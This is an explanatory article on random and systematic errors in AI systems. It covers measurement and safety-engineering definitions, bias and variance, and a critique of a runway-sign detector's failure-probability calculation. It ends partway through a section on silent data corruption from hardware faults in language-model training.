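# Random and systematic errors in AI systems: how each arises, how it is detected and what reduces it

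## Random and systematic errors, and the stages at which they arise

A random error in an artificial intelligence (AI) system varies unpredictably when someone repeats the same operation under the same conditions, and a probability distribution can describe it. For example, a chatbot might answer a question correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth. A systematic error has a fixed cause and recurs under the same conditions until someone changes that cause. For example, a recruitment tool might mark down every applicant from one university because of a mistake in its settings.

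The distinction comes from the science of measurement and is much older than AI. Engineers who design cars, aircraft and industrial machinery use a version of it when they decide how to make a product safe.

### The definitions in measurement and in safety engineering

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, which defines random and systematic error by how they behave when the same thing is measured repeatedly. Random measurement error is the part of the error that "varies in an unpredictable manner" from one measurement to the next. Systematic measurement error "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", so a scale that reads heavier as the room warms up has a systematic error even though the error changes. The two parts add up to the whole error of any single reading.

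Suppose a bathroom scale reads 2 kg too heavy on average, with a scatter of 1 kg (the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a reading from the average). A person who weighs 70 kg might see 71.3, then 72.8, then 71.9. Averaging independent readings divides the scatter by the square root of their number, so the average of 100 readings has a scatter of only 0.1 kg, but it is still about 72 kg. Using 10,000 readings would reduce the scatter of the average to 0.01 kg and leave the 2 kg error unchanged.

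The owner of the scale can't detect the 2 kg offset from the readings alone. Random error is measured against the average of an unlimited number of repeat measurements, which anyone can approximate by stepping on the scale many times. Systematic error is measured against the true value or a trusted standard, so the owner needs an object of known weight to measure the offset and subtract it.

Many AI systems output a category instead of a number, so their errors can't be measured as an amount too high or too low. The entry for *systematic examination error* in the online dictionary of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) applies the idea of systematic error to categories. In its worked example, the right answer is "B". One set of 29 examinations gave B eight times, C nine times, D eight times and E four times; a second set gave B sixteen times, C nine times and E four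 times. The wrong answers C and E make up the systematic error because they recurred in the second set. D is not included because it did not recur, though two sets are few and it might reappear in a third.

Safety engineering distinguishes random from systematic failures by what it takes to eliminate them, whereas measurement distinguishes random from systematic errors by how they behave on repetition. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines the engineering terms in its vocabulary volume (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2018). *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, quotes both definitions. A random hardware failure can occur unpredictably during the life of a part and follows a probability distribution. A systematic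 failure has a deterministic link to a cause that can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or a similar factor.

The two tests can seem to disagree. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a race condition, a software defect in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same piece of memory at the same moment. Whether they collide depends on tiny differences in timing, so a crash may happen once in a thousand runs and look random. It is still a systematic failure in the ISO sense, because its cause is in the code and rewriting the code removes it. The tests agree if "the same conditions" includes the exact timing, since the crash then recurs whenever the conditions do. Safety engineers treat software failures in general as systematic, though they dispute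 whether a trained model's mistakes belong in that class.

Whether a failure is labelled random or systematic affects the safety figures that manufacturers calculate. Standards committees decided to include only random failures in the calculated failure rate, on the assumption that a change of design or procedure would permanently cure a systematic one. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, an article by the functional-safety firm exida, disputes that assumption because fixes do not always work, and until they do, systematic failures occur at seemingly random times and still disable safety devices. The article also says that analysts interpret the definitions so differently that some classify most failures as systematic, which makes equipment look safer than it is. exida recommends counting every failure and reviewing each one for a practical way to prevent it. The article gives no figures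 on how often failures are misclassified, but its argument does not depend on them, because a failure that still occurs should count towards the failure rate whichever label it has.

### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers also separate the cause of a problem from its effects. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie et al., 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state, whether internal or perceptible to users, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

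A cosmic ray can strike a memory chip in a car's computer and flip one binary digit of a stored number. The strike is the fault, and the wrong number is the error. If the error makes the car brake for no reason, the braking is the failure. If the program overwrites the number before using it, there is no failure, and Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never cause one. A fault can also lie dormant. A vision system whose makers left cyclists at night out of its training data may work well for months before it encounters one. The specification can contain a fault of this kind too, since a system can meet its written requirements exactly and still fail if they describe the task badly.

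### Bias, variance and noise

For errors in a number, statisticians can say how much each kind contributes:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

"Expected" means averaged over many repetitions. Squaring makes overshoots and undershoots both count, and large errors count for more than small ones.

The scale's bias, which is its average reading minus the true weight, is 2 kg, and its square is 4. The variance, which is the average squared distance of the readings from their own average, is 1. The noise term appears if we use this morning's reading to forecast what the person will weigh tomorrow morning. Food and water move body weight up or down unpredictably by, say, half a kilogram from one day to the next, which adds 0.5², or 0.25, to the squared error of any forecast, however good the scale.

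The gap between today's reading and tomorrow's weight is the sum of three pieces: the reading minus the average reading, the average reading minus today's true weight, and today's true weight minus tomorrow's. Squaring the sum gives the square of each piece plus some cross products. The cross products average out to zero because the first and last pieces each average zero and are independent of each other, and the middle piece is a constant. The average squared gap is therefore the sum of the average squares of the three pieces, which are the three terms.

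| Procedure | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error (kg²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| Average of 100 readings | 4 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 4.26 |
| One reading, minus 2 kg | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Average of 100 readings, minus 2 kg | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Here, subtracting the offset reduces the error much more than averaging a hundred readings. On a scale with an offset of 0.2 kg and a scatter of 3 kg, averaging helps more, because the squared bias is only 0.04 kg² and the variance is 9 kg².

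The formula carries over to machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program derives its behaviour from examples. Here, repeating the operation means drawing a fresh set of examples and training the model again. Delseny and colleagues trace bias to mistaken assumptions in the learning method, and variance to its sensitivity to small fluctuations in the training data. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship will be wrong in much the same way whichever examples are drawn. A very flexible model can fit the curve, but it also fits the random quirks of each sample, so its predictions change from one training run to the next. Designers usually have to accept more bias to reduce variance, or more variance to reduce bias. The noise term covers cases where identical inputs have different right answers, such as when two patients have indistinguishable scans but only one is ill.

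Whether an error counts as variance depends on what one repeats. If another training run would have changed a wrong prediction, the error is random from the developer's point of view, but people who use the one finished model may get the same wrong answer every time.

### How errors enter a machine-learning system

Avižienis and colleagues divide a system's life into development and use. They count maintenance as development, even though it takes place during use, because a person who modifies a running system can introduce faults just as its original designers could.

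To build a typical machine-learning system, engineers start with examples, such as photographs of skin, each labelled with the right answer. They choose a family of mathematical functions with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, and a loss function, which scores how far a prediction is from the label. An optimisation program then adjusts the parameters until the average loss over the examples is small. Finally, the engineers test the model on examples they held back. They want a small average loss on cases that nobody has collected yet, but they can only estimate that loss from samples.

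Many errors come from the data, since the system's behaviour does too. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022) warns that if the training data contain mistakes or miss part of the range of real cases, the resulting model will be just as flawed. A random error at this stage occurs, for example, when an annotator, the person who assigns the labels, knows the right answer but clicks the wrong button. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) collects documented cases of systematic errors in medicine. Ink marks that surgeons had drawn on the skin influenced a system for recognising melanoma. Another system diagnosed hip fractures mainly from the patient's traits and details of hospital procedure, almost regardless of the X-ray. Such a defect may stay hidden until deployment if the test data have the same gaps as the training data,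 as *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out.

In deployment, engineers install the model on servers or in a device, connect it to its sources of input, and decide what should happen when it gives a particular output. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists timeouts among the failures of the tools and interfaces around a model. A timeout from a momentary surge of traffic is a random error, and a second attempt will usually succeed. Petersen and colleagues report a systematic error in a system that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from one recording site but did poorly on X-rays from others. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to train a model and those it receives in use, so running the same X-ray through the system again does not correct the error.

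Maintenance covers monitoring, repairs, software updates and retraining on newer data. Retraining adds a little random error, because a fresh sample of examples and new random starting values for the parameters will change some individual answers by chance. A systematic error can enter when a system learns from the results of its own decisions. For example, a hiring tool might rank applicants and then learn from the records of who got the job. If it undervalues one group, few members of that group get hired, and the new data seem to confirm the low ranking. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), European Union law requires a system that keeps learning after deployment to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that skewed outputs influence later inputs.

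### Human-caused errors and systematic errors

Whether an error is random or systematic is a separate question from whether a person caused it, although most of the systematic errors above go back to somebody's decision. An annotator who clicks the wrong button makes a human error, but it is random because nobody can predict which photograph it will affect, and the same annotator would probably get that photograph right on another day. If the written guideline tells annotators to label motor scooters as bicycles, the error is also human, but it is systematic. The annotators who follow the guideline most carefully will make this mistake most consistently, and hiring a hundred more of them will only add to the agreement on the wrong label.

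Hardware can produce the opposite case, a systematic error without any mistake by the people who built the AI. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) simulates failures in the large clusters of servers used to train AI models. Its random failures include digits flipped by cosmic rays. Its systematic failures come from manufacturing variations, wear or faulty configuration, and tend to affect the same servers repeatedly, though at random times. The simulator uses the same type of probability distribution for both kinds, but gives servers prone to systematic failures a higher failure rate.

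The right response to a crash in these clusters depends on its cause. When a server crashes, the job restarts on another machine from its last saved state. If a cosmic ray caused the crash, nothing more is necessary. A faulty server, however, will crash again if it returns to work unrepaired, so operators test it and then repair or retire it. Because one crash does not show which kind it was, Pattabiraman and colleagues describe keeping a score of each server's recent failures and removing any server that passes a threshold. Even so, some repairs fail, and some tests wrongly identify a healthy machine as faulty.

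Repetition and redundancy (averaging, second attempts, spare parts, extra annotators) generally reduce random errors, while reducing systematic errors usually requires changing their cause. Spare components help less the more often they fail together, and models with similar training often make the same mistakes. To change the cause of a systematic error, someone has to notice the error, trace it correctly and have the authority to change what produced it.

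## Whether a trained model's mistakes count as random or systematic

Safety engineers disagree about whether a trained model's mistakes are random, systematic or both. The answer affects what a developer has to prove. Safety standards set numerical limits for random hardware failures, but they rely on a strict development process to prevent systematic failures, which include all software failures.

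### Why hardware gets a number and software gets a process

In aviation, the permitted failure rate depends on how bad the consequences would be. Delseny and colleagues give the limit for a highly critical function on a large transport aircraft, such as flight control, as one loss per billion flight hours. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives a limit of one per thousand flight hours for a failure with minor effects, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload. Engineers divide the limit among the parts of a system using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that would cause the larger one.

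This works for hardware because a manufacturer can measure how often a part fails. If 10 out of 10,000 relays fail in a 1,000-hour test, the failure rate is about one per million hours. The relays fail at different times, so each one adds information. Running 10,000 copies of a program on the same inputs would give no more information than running one, because every copy would have the same bugs and give the same outputs.

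Standards therefore ask software developers for evidence of careful work. Pai explains that the guidelines for aviation software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Developers must instead look for errors and correct them, more rigorously when the possible effects are more severe. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) counted 75 software development techniques in the standard for cars. Its recommendations depend on four levels of risk, from A to D. For example, it highly recommends independent parallel redundancy only at level D.

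According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469, safety functions once consisted entirely of hardware, and engineers concentrated on random failures. When software took over these functions, engineers turned their attention to mistakes in the design and development process.

A trained model fits the distinction between random and systematic errors badly. It runs as software, but its developers expect it to be wrong on some share of inputs even if they make no mistakes in building it.

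### The case that a fixed model fails systematically

Pai considers a model that stops learning before it goes into use. Such a model is a fixed mathematical function, so identical inputs always produce identical outputs. If it misreads a photograph of a sign once, it will misread that photograph every time, and so will every other copy of the model. Pai therefore calls the model's responses systematic, whether they are right or wrong.

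Salay and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about cars. Faults in a network's training data or design can only increase the share of inputs that get a wrong output. Most failures of ordinary software are also wrong outputs for particular inputs, so they concluded that the existing advice in ISO 26262 on analysing failures applies to learned components too. Some faults that look peculiar to neural networks are also ordinary software faults. For instance, if a connection in a running network changes at random, the fault is in the software that runs the network.

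Treating a trained model's mistakes as systematic has the advantage of prompting engineers to look for causes. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system for distinguishing bears from dogs that took snow in the background as evidence of a bear. An engineer who thought its mistakes were random might run the system twice or install a second copy, and would get the same wrong answers. Training it on dogs in snow and bears on grass would be more likely to help.

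Developers normally respond to systematic failures by removing faults until they have good reason to believe the program is correct, but nobody can do this for a model that recognises pedestrians. ISO 26262 assumes that developers have a complete specification against which to check their work. Salay and colleagues point out that a set of training examples is always incomplete, and that it may be impossible to write complete rules for what a pedestrian looks like. A developer can add a partial rule, such as one that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, to reject some false detections. However good the development process, the finished model will still be wrong on some inputs, and a standard based only on process gives no way to judge how many errors are acceptable.

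However, chatbots and some other systems choose their outputs partly at random, so the same input is guaranteed to produce the same output only if the random numbers are also the same.

### The case that learning produces both kinds

According to Delseny and colleagues, ISO 26262 considers both random and systematic failures in hardware but only systematic ones in software. They think this is wrong for machine learning, a statistical procedure whose results depend partly on chance. They conclude that current software standards do not apply to learned software and that new ones must deal with both kinds of error. The National Academies similarly attribute the high error rates of learned components partly to their "inherently statistical nature" and partly to incomplete views of the surroundings, such as when one object hides another.

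The white paper by Delseny and colleagues also divides a model's error into three parts, which helps to show where chance enters. Approximation error is the gap between the true relationship and the best function in the family that the designers chose, and it does not depend on chance. Estimation error comes from the particular sample of training examples. Optimisation error arises because the training program may stop before it finds the best function for those examples.

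The result of training can depend on the network's random starting values. Salay and colleagues note that training twice on the same data may therefore produce two different networks. Even if the two behave alike, their internal structures may be very different, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment after retraining.

Treating the model's error rate as a quantity in its own right also helps engineers decide where to spend effort. Delseny and colleagues compare it with the risk that is acceptable for the whole system:

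- If the model's error rate is much higher than the acceptable risk, more careful engineering of the model will not close the gap. The system needs an independent safeguard that filters out the model's errors.
- If the two are of similar size, developers have to control the model's statistical errors and their own engineering mistakes together.
- If the model's error rate is much lower, engineering mistakes are the larger danger and the existing standards are enough.

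The white paper describes this part of its analysis as work in progress that may contain inaccuracies, and the argument has a gap. It describes variation between the models that training could have produced, but a passenger's car runs only one of them. Random hardware failures in the ISO sense occur during the life of a part, but a finished model does not wear out, and the chance events in its training ended before the car left the factory.

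### The case for giving systematic failures a probability

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues accept that trained models fail systematically but still want a numerical target for them. Like exida, they point out that systematic faults also add to the failure rate. Some faults will survive any amount of checking, especially in a trained model, so engineers should estimate how often those faults will cause a failure.

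The probability comes from the inputs, which arrive partly by chance. Pai defines it as follows:

probability of failure = the sum of P(x) over every input x that the model gets wrong

A model's probability of failure depends on both the model and P(x), the probability that input x occurs. For example, a sign reader might fail on every snow-covered sign and read all others correctly. If 2 of every 1,000 signs on its route are snow-covered, its probability of failure is 0.002, although nothing inside the reader is random. On a mountain road where 300 of every 1,000 signs are snow-covered, the same reader's probability of failure is 0.3.

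Kläs and colleagues illustrate their method with a hypothetical recogniser of German stop signs. The probability that it misses a sign without warning must be below 0.002, and they want 99.99% confidence that it is. They assume a test on 100,000 images of stop signs. A recogniser at the limit would miss 200 of these on average, but a worse one might miss fewer than 200 if the test happened to contain easy images. To allow for this, they require fewer than 149 misses.

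They then allow for systematic problems that the test cannot reveal, such as Germany redesigning its stop signs or the car crossing into France. They suppose that 0.0005 of all inputs fall outside the intended conditions in this way. Because nobody can test a representative sample of everything unfamiliar, they count each of these inputs as a failure, which reduces the limit for the test from 0.002 to about 0.0015. If 0.001 of the labels in the test images are wrong, and each wrong label might hide a real failure, the original test must produce fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149.

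This position seems the most useful one for deciding whether a system is safe enough to use. It still gives engineers a reason to look for causes, and it gives them a number to compare with the target. But the less the test images resemble real conditions, the less reliable that number is, and an average can hide a rare condition in which the model nearly always fails. The National Academies conclude that learned components currently fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because these components discount rare events, and want developers to verify accuracy across all the conditions in which a system is meant to operate.

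### How the answer depends on what is repeated

Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear which operation someone has in mind when they talk about repetition.

| What is repeated | What can change | What happens to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same input to the same model | Nothing | It recurs every time |
| The use of one model on new inputs | Which inputs arrive | It occurs as often as the inputs that cause it |
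| The training run | The sample of examples and the random starting values | It may disappear, and new ones may appear |

The systematic view belongs in the first row of the table, Kläs and colleagues' probability in the second, and the randomness that Delseny and colleagues emphasise in the third.

A chance event in training can become a repeatable error in the finished model. Suppose engineers train a sign reader 100 times with different starting values, and 20 of the resulting models misread a certain faded stop sign. Before the engineers choose a model, this is a random error with a probability of 0.2. If the company then installs one of those 20 models in all its cars, the whole fleet will keep misreading that sign.

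Retraining the model would probably correct this error, since 80 of the 100 models read the sign correctly. But if the training data contained no faded signs, perhaps all 100 models would fail, and the engineers would need new data. A driver can't tell these two situations apart, because the car drives past the sign in both. Retraining can also change other answers by chance, so the engineers have to repeat their safety tests.

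A camera almost never produces the same image twice, because the car moves, the light changes and the sensor adds a little noise. If the model only just recognises a sign, these small changes may make it wrong on one image and right on the next, so its mistakes will look random. If the sign is unlike anything in the training data, the model may be wrong on every image. This difference matters for any system that relies on several images in a row.

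### A runway-sign detector that takes twelve images

Pai analyses a system of this kind, an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. As the aircraft taxis, a neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera to detect No Entry signs, which mark restricted areas of the airport. If the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew. Pilots still watch for the signs themselves, so the alert is a second layer of protection and its failure counts as minor.

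The alert must therefore fail no more than once per thousand flight hours. An earlier safety assessment gave the detector a share of this limit, 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Aircraft meet two No Entry signs per flight on average, so Pai halves that figure to get a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000.

The network examines 12 images in succession. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, in any order, so it misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. Pai requires the network to miss a sign in no more than one image in ten, and treats the images as independent, like 12 tosses of a biased coin. The probability of missing the sign is then

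P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 12 images the network misses. For exactly 7 misses there are 792 ways, each with a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000000059. Together they have a probability of about 0.000047. Eight misses add about 0.000003, and higher numbers add very little. The total is about 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000.

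On this calculation, a system whose network fails on one image in ten misses one sign in 20,000, which is within the limit of one in 5,000. The network's miss rate could rise from 0.1 to about 0.124 before the system reached the limit.

The calculation holds only if the misses are independent. If a single cause made the network miss all 12 images of one sign in ten and no images of the others, the network would still miss one image in ten. But the system would miss one sign in ten, which is about 2,000 times the calculated rate and 500 times the limit.

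The 12 images are likely to share causes of error because they are taken so close together in time. Pai gives a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), 3 seconds for the pilot to react, braking at 6 metres per second squared and a detection distance of 85 metres. The aircraft travels about 46 metres before the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. This leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images. Pai's assumptions exclude a faulty camera and corrupted data but not a faded sign or a low sun behind it, and neither of these will change much in 1.2 seconds.

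The table below compares independent misses with three other patterns. In the second row, one approach in ten takes place in poor light. The network misses half the images on those approaches and one in 18 on the rest, so it again misses one in ten overall. Even though the misses within each approach are independent, the system misses almost 4% of signs.

| Pattern of misses | Share of images missed | Share of signs missed | Compared with the limit of 0.0002 |
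|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 | 0.00005 | A quarter of the limit |
| Half the images in poor light, 1 in 18 otherwise | 0.1 | 0.039 | About 190 times the limit |
| All 12 images of one sign in ten | 0.1 | 0.1 | 500 times the limit |
| The first 5 images of every sign | 0.42 | 0 | Within the limit |

The last row shows that a network can also fall far short of Pai's requirement without endangering the system. That network misses every sign while the sign is far away, then detects it in the remaining 7 images. One can infer little about the share of signs missed from the share of images missed without knowing how the misses cluster.

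### Pai's defence of the calculation

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, since they form a sequence from one camera, but argues that the requirements are valid anyway. The detector's behaviour can range from always right to always wrong, with random behaviour in between. Pai chose the figure of 0.1 so that a randomly failing detector would stay within the limit, and infers that any detector that verifiably meets the requirements will also do so, even if its failures are systematic.

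The requirement on single images does not guarantee this. A network that misses all 12 images of one sign in ten meets that requirement exactly, yet the system exceeds its limit 500 times over. Random behaviour lies between always right and always wrong, and detectors whose misses cluster can fall anywhere between random and always wrong.

A network that misses 10% of images misses an average of 1.2 out of every 12. The system misses a sign only if the network misses at least 7 images of it, so however the misses cluster, the system can miss at most 1.2 ÷ 7, or about 17%, of signs. By the same reasoning, a network would need a miss rate of about 0.00012 per image to guarantee the limit for any pattern of misses, which is over 800 times stricter than 0.1.

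One of Pai's other requirements limits the share of misses in a set of 12 images to 0.187, or about two images, but this does not solve the problem. If the limit applied to every set, it would rule out a network that misses whole signs. It would also rule out the independent network in Pai's own calculation, which misses three or more images in about 11% of sets. If it applied only to the average over many sets, both networks would pass.

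Pai's better argument is that the assumption that misses are independent serves only to set the requirements. Engineers must verify the finished detector on realistic sequences of images, and Pai warns them not to assume independence when they do. They must also check all ten requirements, including the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000. A large enough test of that limit would reveal the effect of shared causes.

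The defence therefore holds if engineers carry out that test, but then the evidence of safety comes from the test, and the calculation adds little. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, engineers would need about 15,000 independent approaches to signs without a miss, in conditions that represent real use. The 12 images from one approach would count as one trial. Pai's estimate of at least 26,393 independent samples is for checking the miss rate on single images.

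The figure of 0.1 is still a reasonable starting point for designing the network, provided that shared causes are very rare. If a shared cause made the network miss all 12 images of more than about 15 in every 100,000 signs, the system would exceed its limit even if all its other misses were independent.

### What the current standards do

TR 5469 keeps the division between random hardware failures and systematic failures, and treats AI mainly as a new source of systematic ones. ISO/IEC considers the methods for avoiding such failures in ordinary software well established, but notes that developers of learned functions work less from specifications and more from data. The report therefore adds measures against systematic failures. One annex covers how the software part of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, applies to AI. The report also has a section on designing AI systems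 with statistical evaluation. As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no binding requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it.

The specification for cars, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), instead separates malfunctions from functional insufficiencies, which are limits on what a system can do even when nothing in it has broken. A detector that cannot recognise faded signs has a functional insufficiency. The specification adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448, a standard on whether a vehicle function is safe when it works as designed, for insufficiencies. Engineers can therefore deal with the detector's weakness without first deciding whether to call its mistakes random or systematic.

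ISO does not think detailed requirements could suit every use of AI in vehicles. Each project has to make its own case that its system is safe, and the specification includes a section on the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments in making that case.

ISO and IEC are also preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with the same title as TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. BSI, the British standards body, reports that specialists in AI and in functional safety are drafting it together. DIN, the German standards institute, describes Part 1 on its project page *Artificial intelligence* as a set of requirements for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. Part 3 will contain examples of application. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, the latest recorded stage, so its content may still change.

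## Hardware faults in training and in use

Faults in the chips that run AI can be random or systematic, although safety standards associate random failures with hardware. A transient fault disturbs one computation and vanishes, as when a cosmic ray flips a bit in a memory cell. A permanent fault stays in the device and can cause more errors. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces permanent faults to manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, weak parts that fail early in a chip's life, and wear.

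A permanent fault does not always cause errors. The simplest kind leaves one point in a circuit stuck at 0 or 1 whatever the input. Other defects slow a signal down, so it arrives too late only at certain temperatures, voltages or workloads. These intermittent faults look random in the output, even though their cause is fixed.

According to *PHOENIX* (2026), a hardware fault that reaches the software can have no effect, crash the program or cause silent data corruption, in which the hardware produces a wrong result without raising an alarm. Silent data corruption is harder for operators to notice than a crash because the program keeps running with the wrong result.

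### What a flipped bit does to a number

Computers store an AI model's numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction.

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The number 0.75 is 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its fraction is 0.5 and its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. The effect of a single flip depends on its position:

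| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Last bit of the fraction | About 0.754 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Fourth-lowest exponent bit | About 0.003 |
| Highest exponent bit | About 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping a bit in the fraction changes the size of a number by at most half its value. The exponent bits, numbered from 0 to 7, stand for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. Changing bit j from 0 to 1 adds 2^j to the exponent, which multiplies the value by 2^(2^j). Changing it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor. For the highest bit, that factor is 2¹²⁸.

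A bit flip that enlarges a number usually does more damage than one that shrinks it, because a huge number dominates any sum it enters, while a tiny one only loses its own contribution. Any floating-point number with a magnitude below 2 has a 0 in its highest exponent bit, so flipping that bit can only enlarge the number.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, tested the bit positions one at a time. They trained a small language model for 1,000 steps and, in one step out of ten, flipped a bit in the inputs to its matrix multiplications, which make up much of the arithmetic. Only flips in the exponent measurably affected the model's loss.

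### How a wrong value reaches the weights

Training adjusts a network's parameters, or weights, in many small steps. In the forward pass, the network processes some examples and the program computes the loss. In the backward pass, the program works back from the loss to compute the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The optimiser then uses the gradient to adjust the weights. In large projects, thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic, process different examples and combine their gradients. A wrong value from one GPU can therefore change every copy of the model.

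Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults in the forward pass mostly caused brief disturbances, while faults in the backward pass did more harm because they corrupted the gradient directly.

Most optimisers limit the damage by clipping. If the overall size of the gradient exceeds a threshold, the optimiser scales every entry down by the same factor:

clipped gradient = gradient × threshold ÷ size of gradient

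Suppose the clipping threshold is 1 and the gradient normally has a size of about 2, but a flipped bit changes one entry to 10,000. Clipping then divides every entry by about 10,000. The corrupted entry becomes about 1 and the others shrink almost to zero, so the training examples have almost no effect on the update in that step. If the size overflows to infinity, the scaling factor is zero and the work of all the GPUs in that step is lost.

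The corrupted entry then affects later steps too, because a widely used optimiser, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight. Leaving out some small terms, and with the settings that Altenbernd and colleagues used, its rule is:

m = 0.9 × previous m + 0.1 × gradient

v = 0.999 × previous v + 0.001 × gradient²

change in weight = learning rate × m ÷ √v

The learning rate is a small number that sets the pace of training. With a steady gradient, m ÷ √v is about 1, so the weight moves by about one learning rate per step. If a fault lasting less than a microsecond changes a normally tiny gradient to 1, m jumps to 0.1 and √v to about 0.03, so the weight immediately moves by about three learning rates. Because m shrinks by only a tenth per step, the weight keeps moving the wrong way, by about 30 learning rates in total unless later gradients push it back. Meanwhile, v shrinks by only a thousandth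 per step, so the weight responds less to correct gradients for a thousand steps or more, which can take hours.

Training can recover from occasional faults. Altenbernd and colleagues measured a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps without faults. The loss was still 4.30 with a fault in every thousandth step, and 4.33 with a fault in every hundredth. It rose to 4.77 with a fault in every tenth step, and to 7.38 with a fault in every step, when the model had no fault-free steps in which to recover.

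Tyagi and colleagues argue that models able to tolerate occasional transient faults during training may not tolerate permanent ones, which keep causing errors. They simulated defects in the circuits of an Nvidia H100 GPU and inserted the resulting errors into 7,664 training runs. The models withstood infrequent errors, but even moderately frequent errors in some circuits and number formats could make training break down.

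### Training on machines known to be faulty

Artificial faults may differ from real ones, so Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, used 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they silently corrupted data. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. They fixed the order of every calculation so that any two healthy machines would give bit-for-bit identical results. Any difference within a pair therefore had to come from the fault.

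Because errors build up, the researchers made the comparison at three levels. At the first two, they kept replacing the faulty machine's numbers with the healthy machine's:

- **Single computations.** They corrected the results after each major block of the network. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. The worst got nearly 3% of the values in one type of block wrong, while several got fewer than one in a million wrong. Some wrong values differed from the right ones by more than a hundredfold.
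- **Single training steps.** They corrected the weights after each step. The disturbance to the gradient was at most 5.1% of the size of the true gradient, and stayed below 2% on 12 machines.
- **Whole training runs.** They corrected nothing. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, the loss was almost identical on faulty and healthy machines, but the weights drifted apart.

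One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift quickly. The speed of the drift was similar on most machines even though their error rates were very different. Ma and colleagues infer that the errors only start the drift, and that training then amplifies small differences.

The effect of hardware faults was often no worse than ordinary variance between training runs. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, training it further on particular tasks. On mathematics questions, the model fine-tuned on one faulty machine gave different answers from the healthy machine's model 42% of the time, but the two were about equally accurate. Shuffling the training examples differently on a healthy machine changed 57% of the answers.

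Fine-tuning on a reading-comprehension task was less predictable. The loss spiked on three faulty machines and recovered on two of them. On the third, the spike came near the end of training, and the finished model answered no questions correctly, while the model trained on the healthy machine answered about 91% correctly.

A single faulty machine did all the computation in each of these runs. In a large cluster, it would contribute only a small part of the gradient, but it would have many more chances to cause a spike during a run lasting months. Ma and colleagues saw no spikes in pretraining and suggest that their runs may have been too short or their models too small. One machine persistently corrupted its calculations without visibly changing the loss, so monitoring the loss does not reliably reveal such faults.

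### Lasting damage with little immediate sign

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, inserted transient errors at chosen places in two small language models to find out which parts of a model are most vulnerable. In 1% of training steps, they picked 100,000 numbers at random from the output of one component on one GPU and flipped four random bits in each. They did this separately for the forward and backward passes. They recorded the largest rise in loss during training and the rise that remained at the end, and compared these with the differences between repeated fault-free runs.

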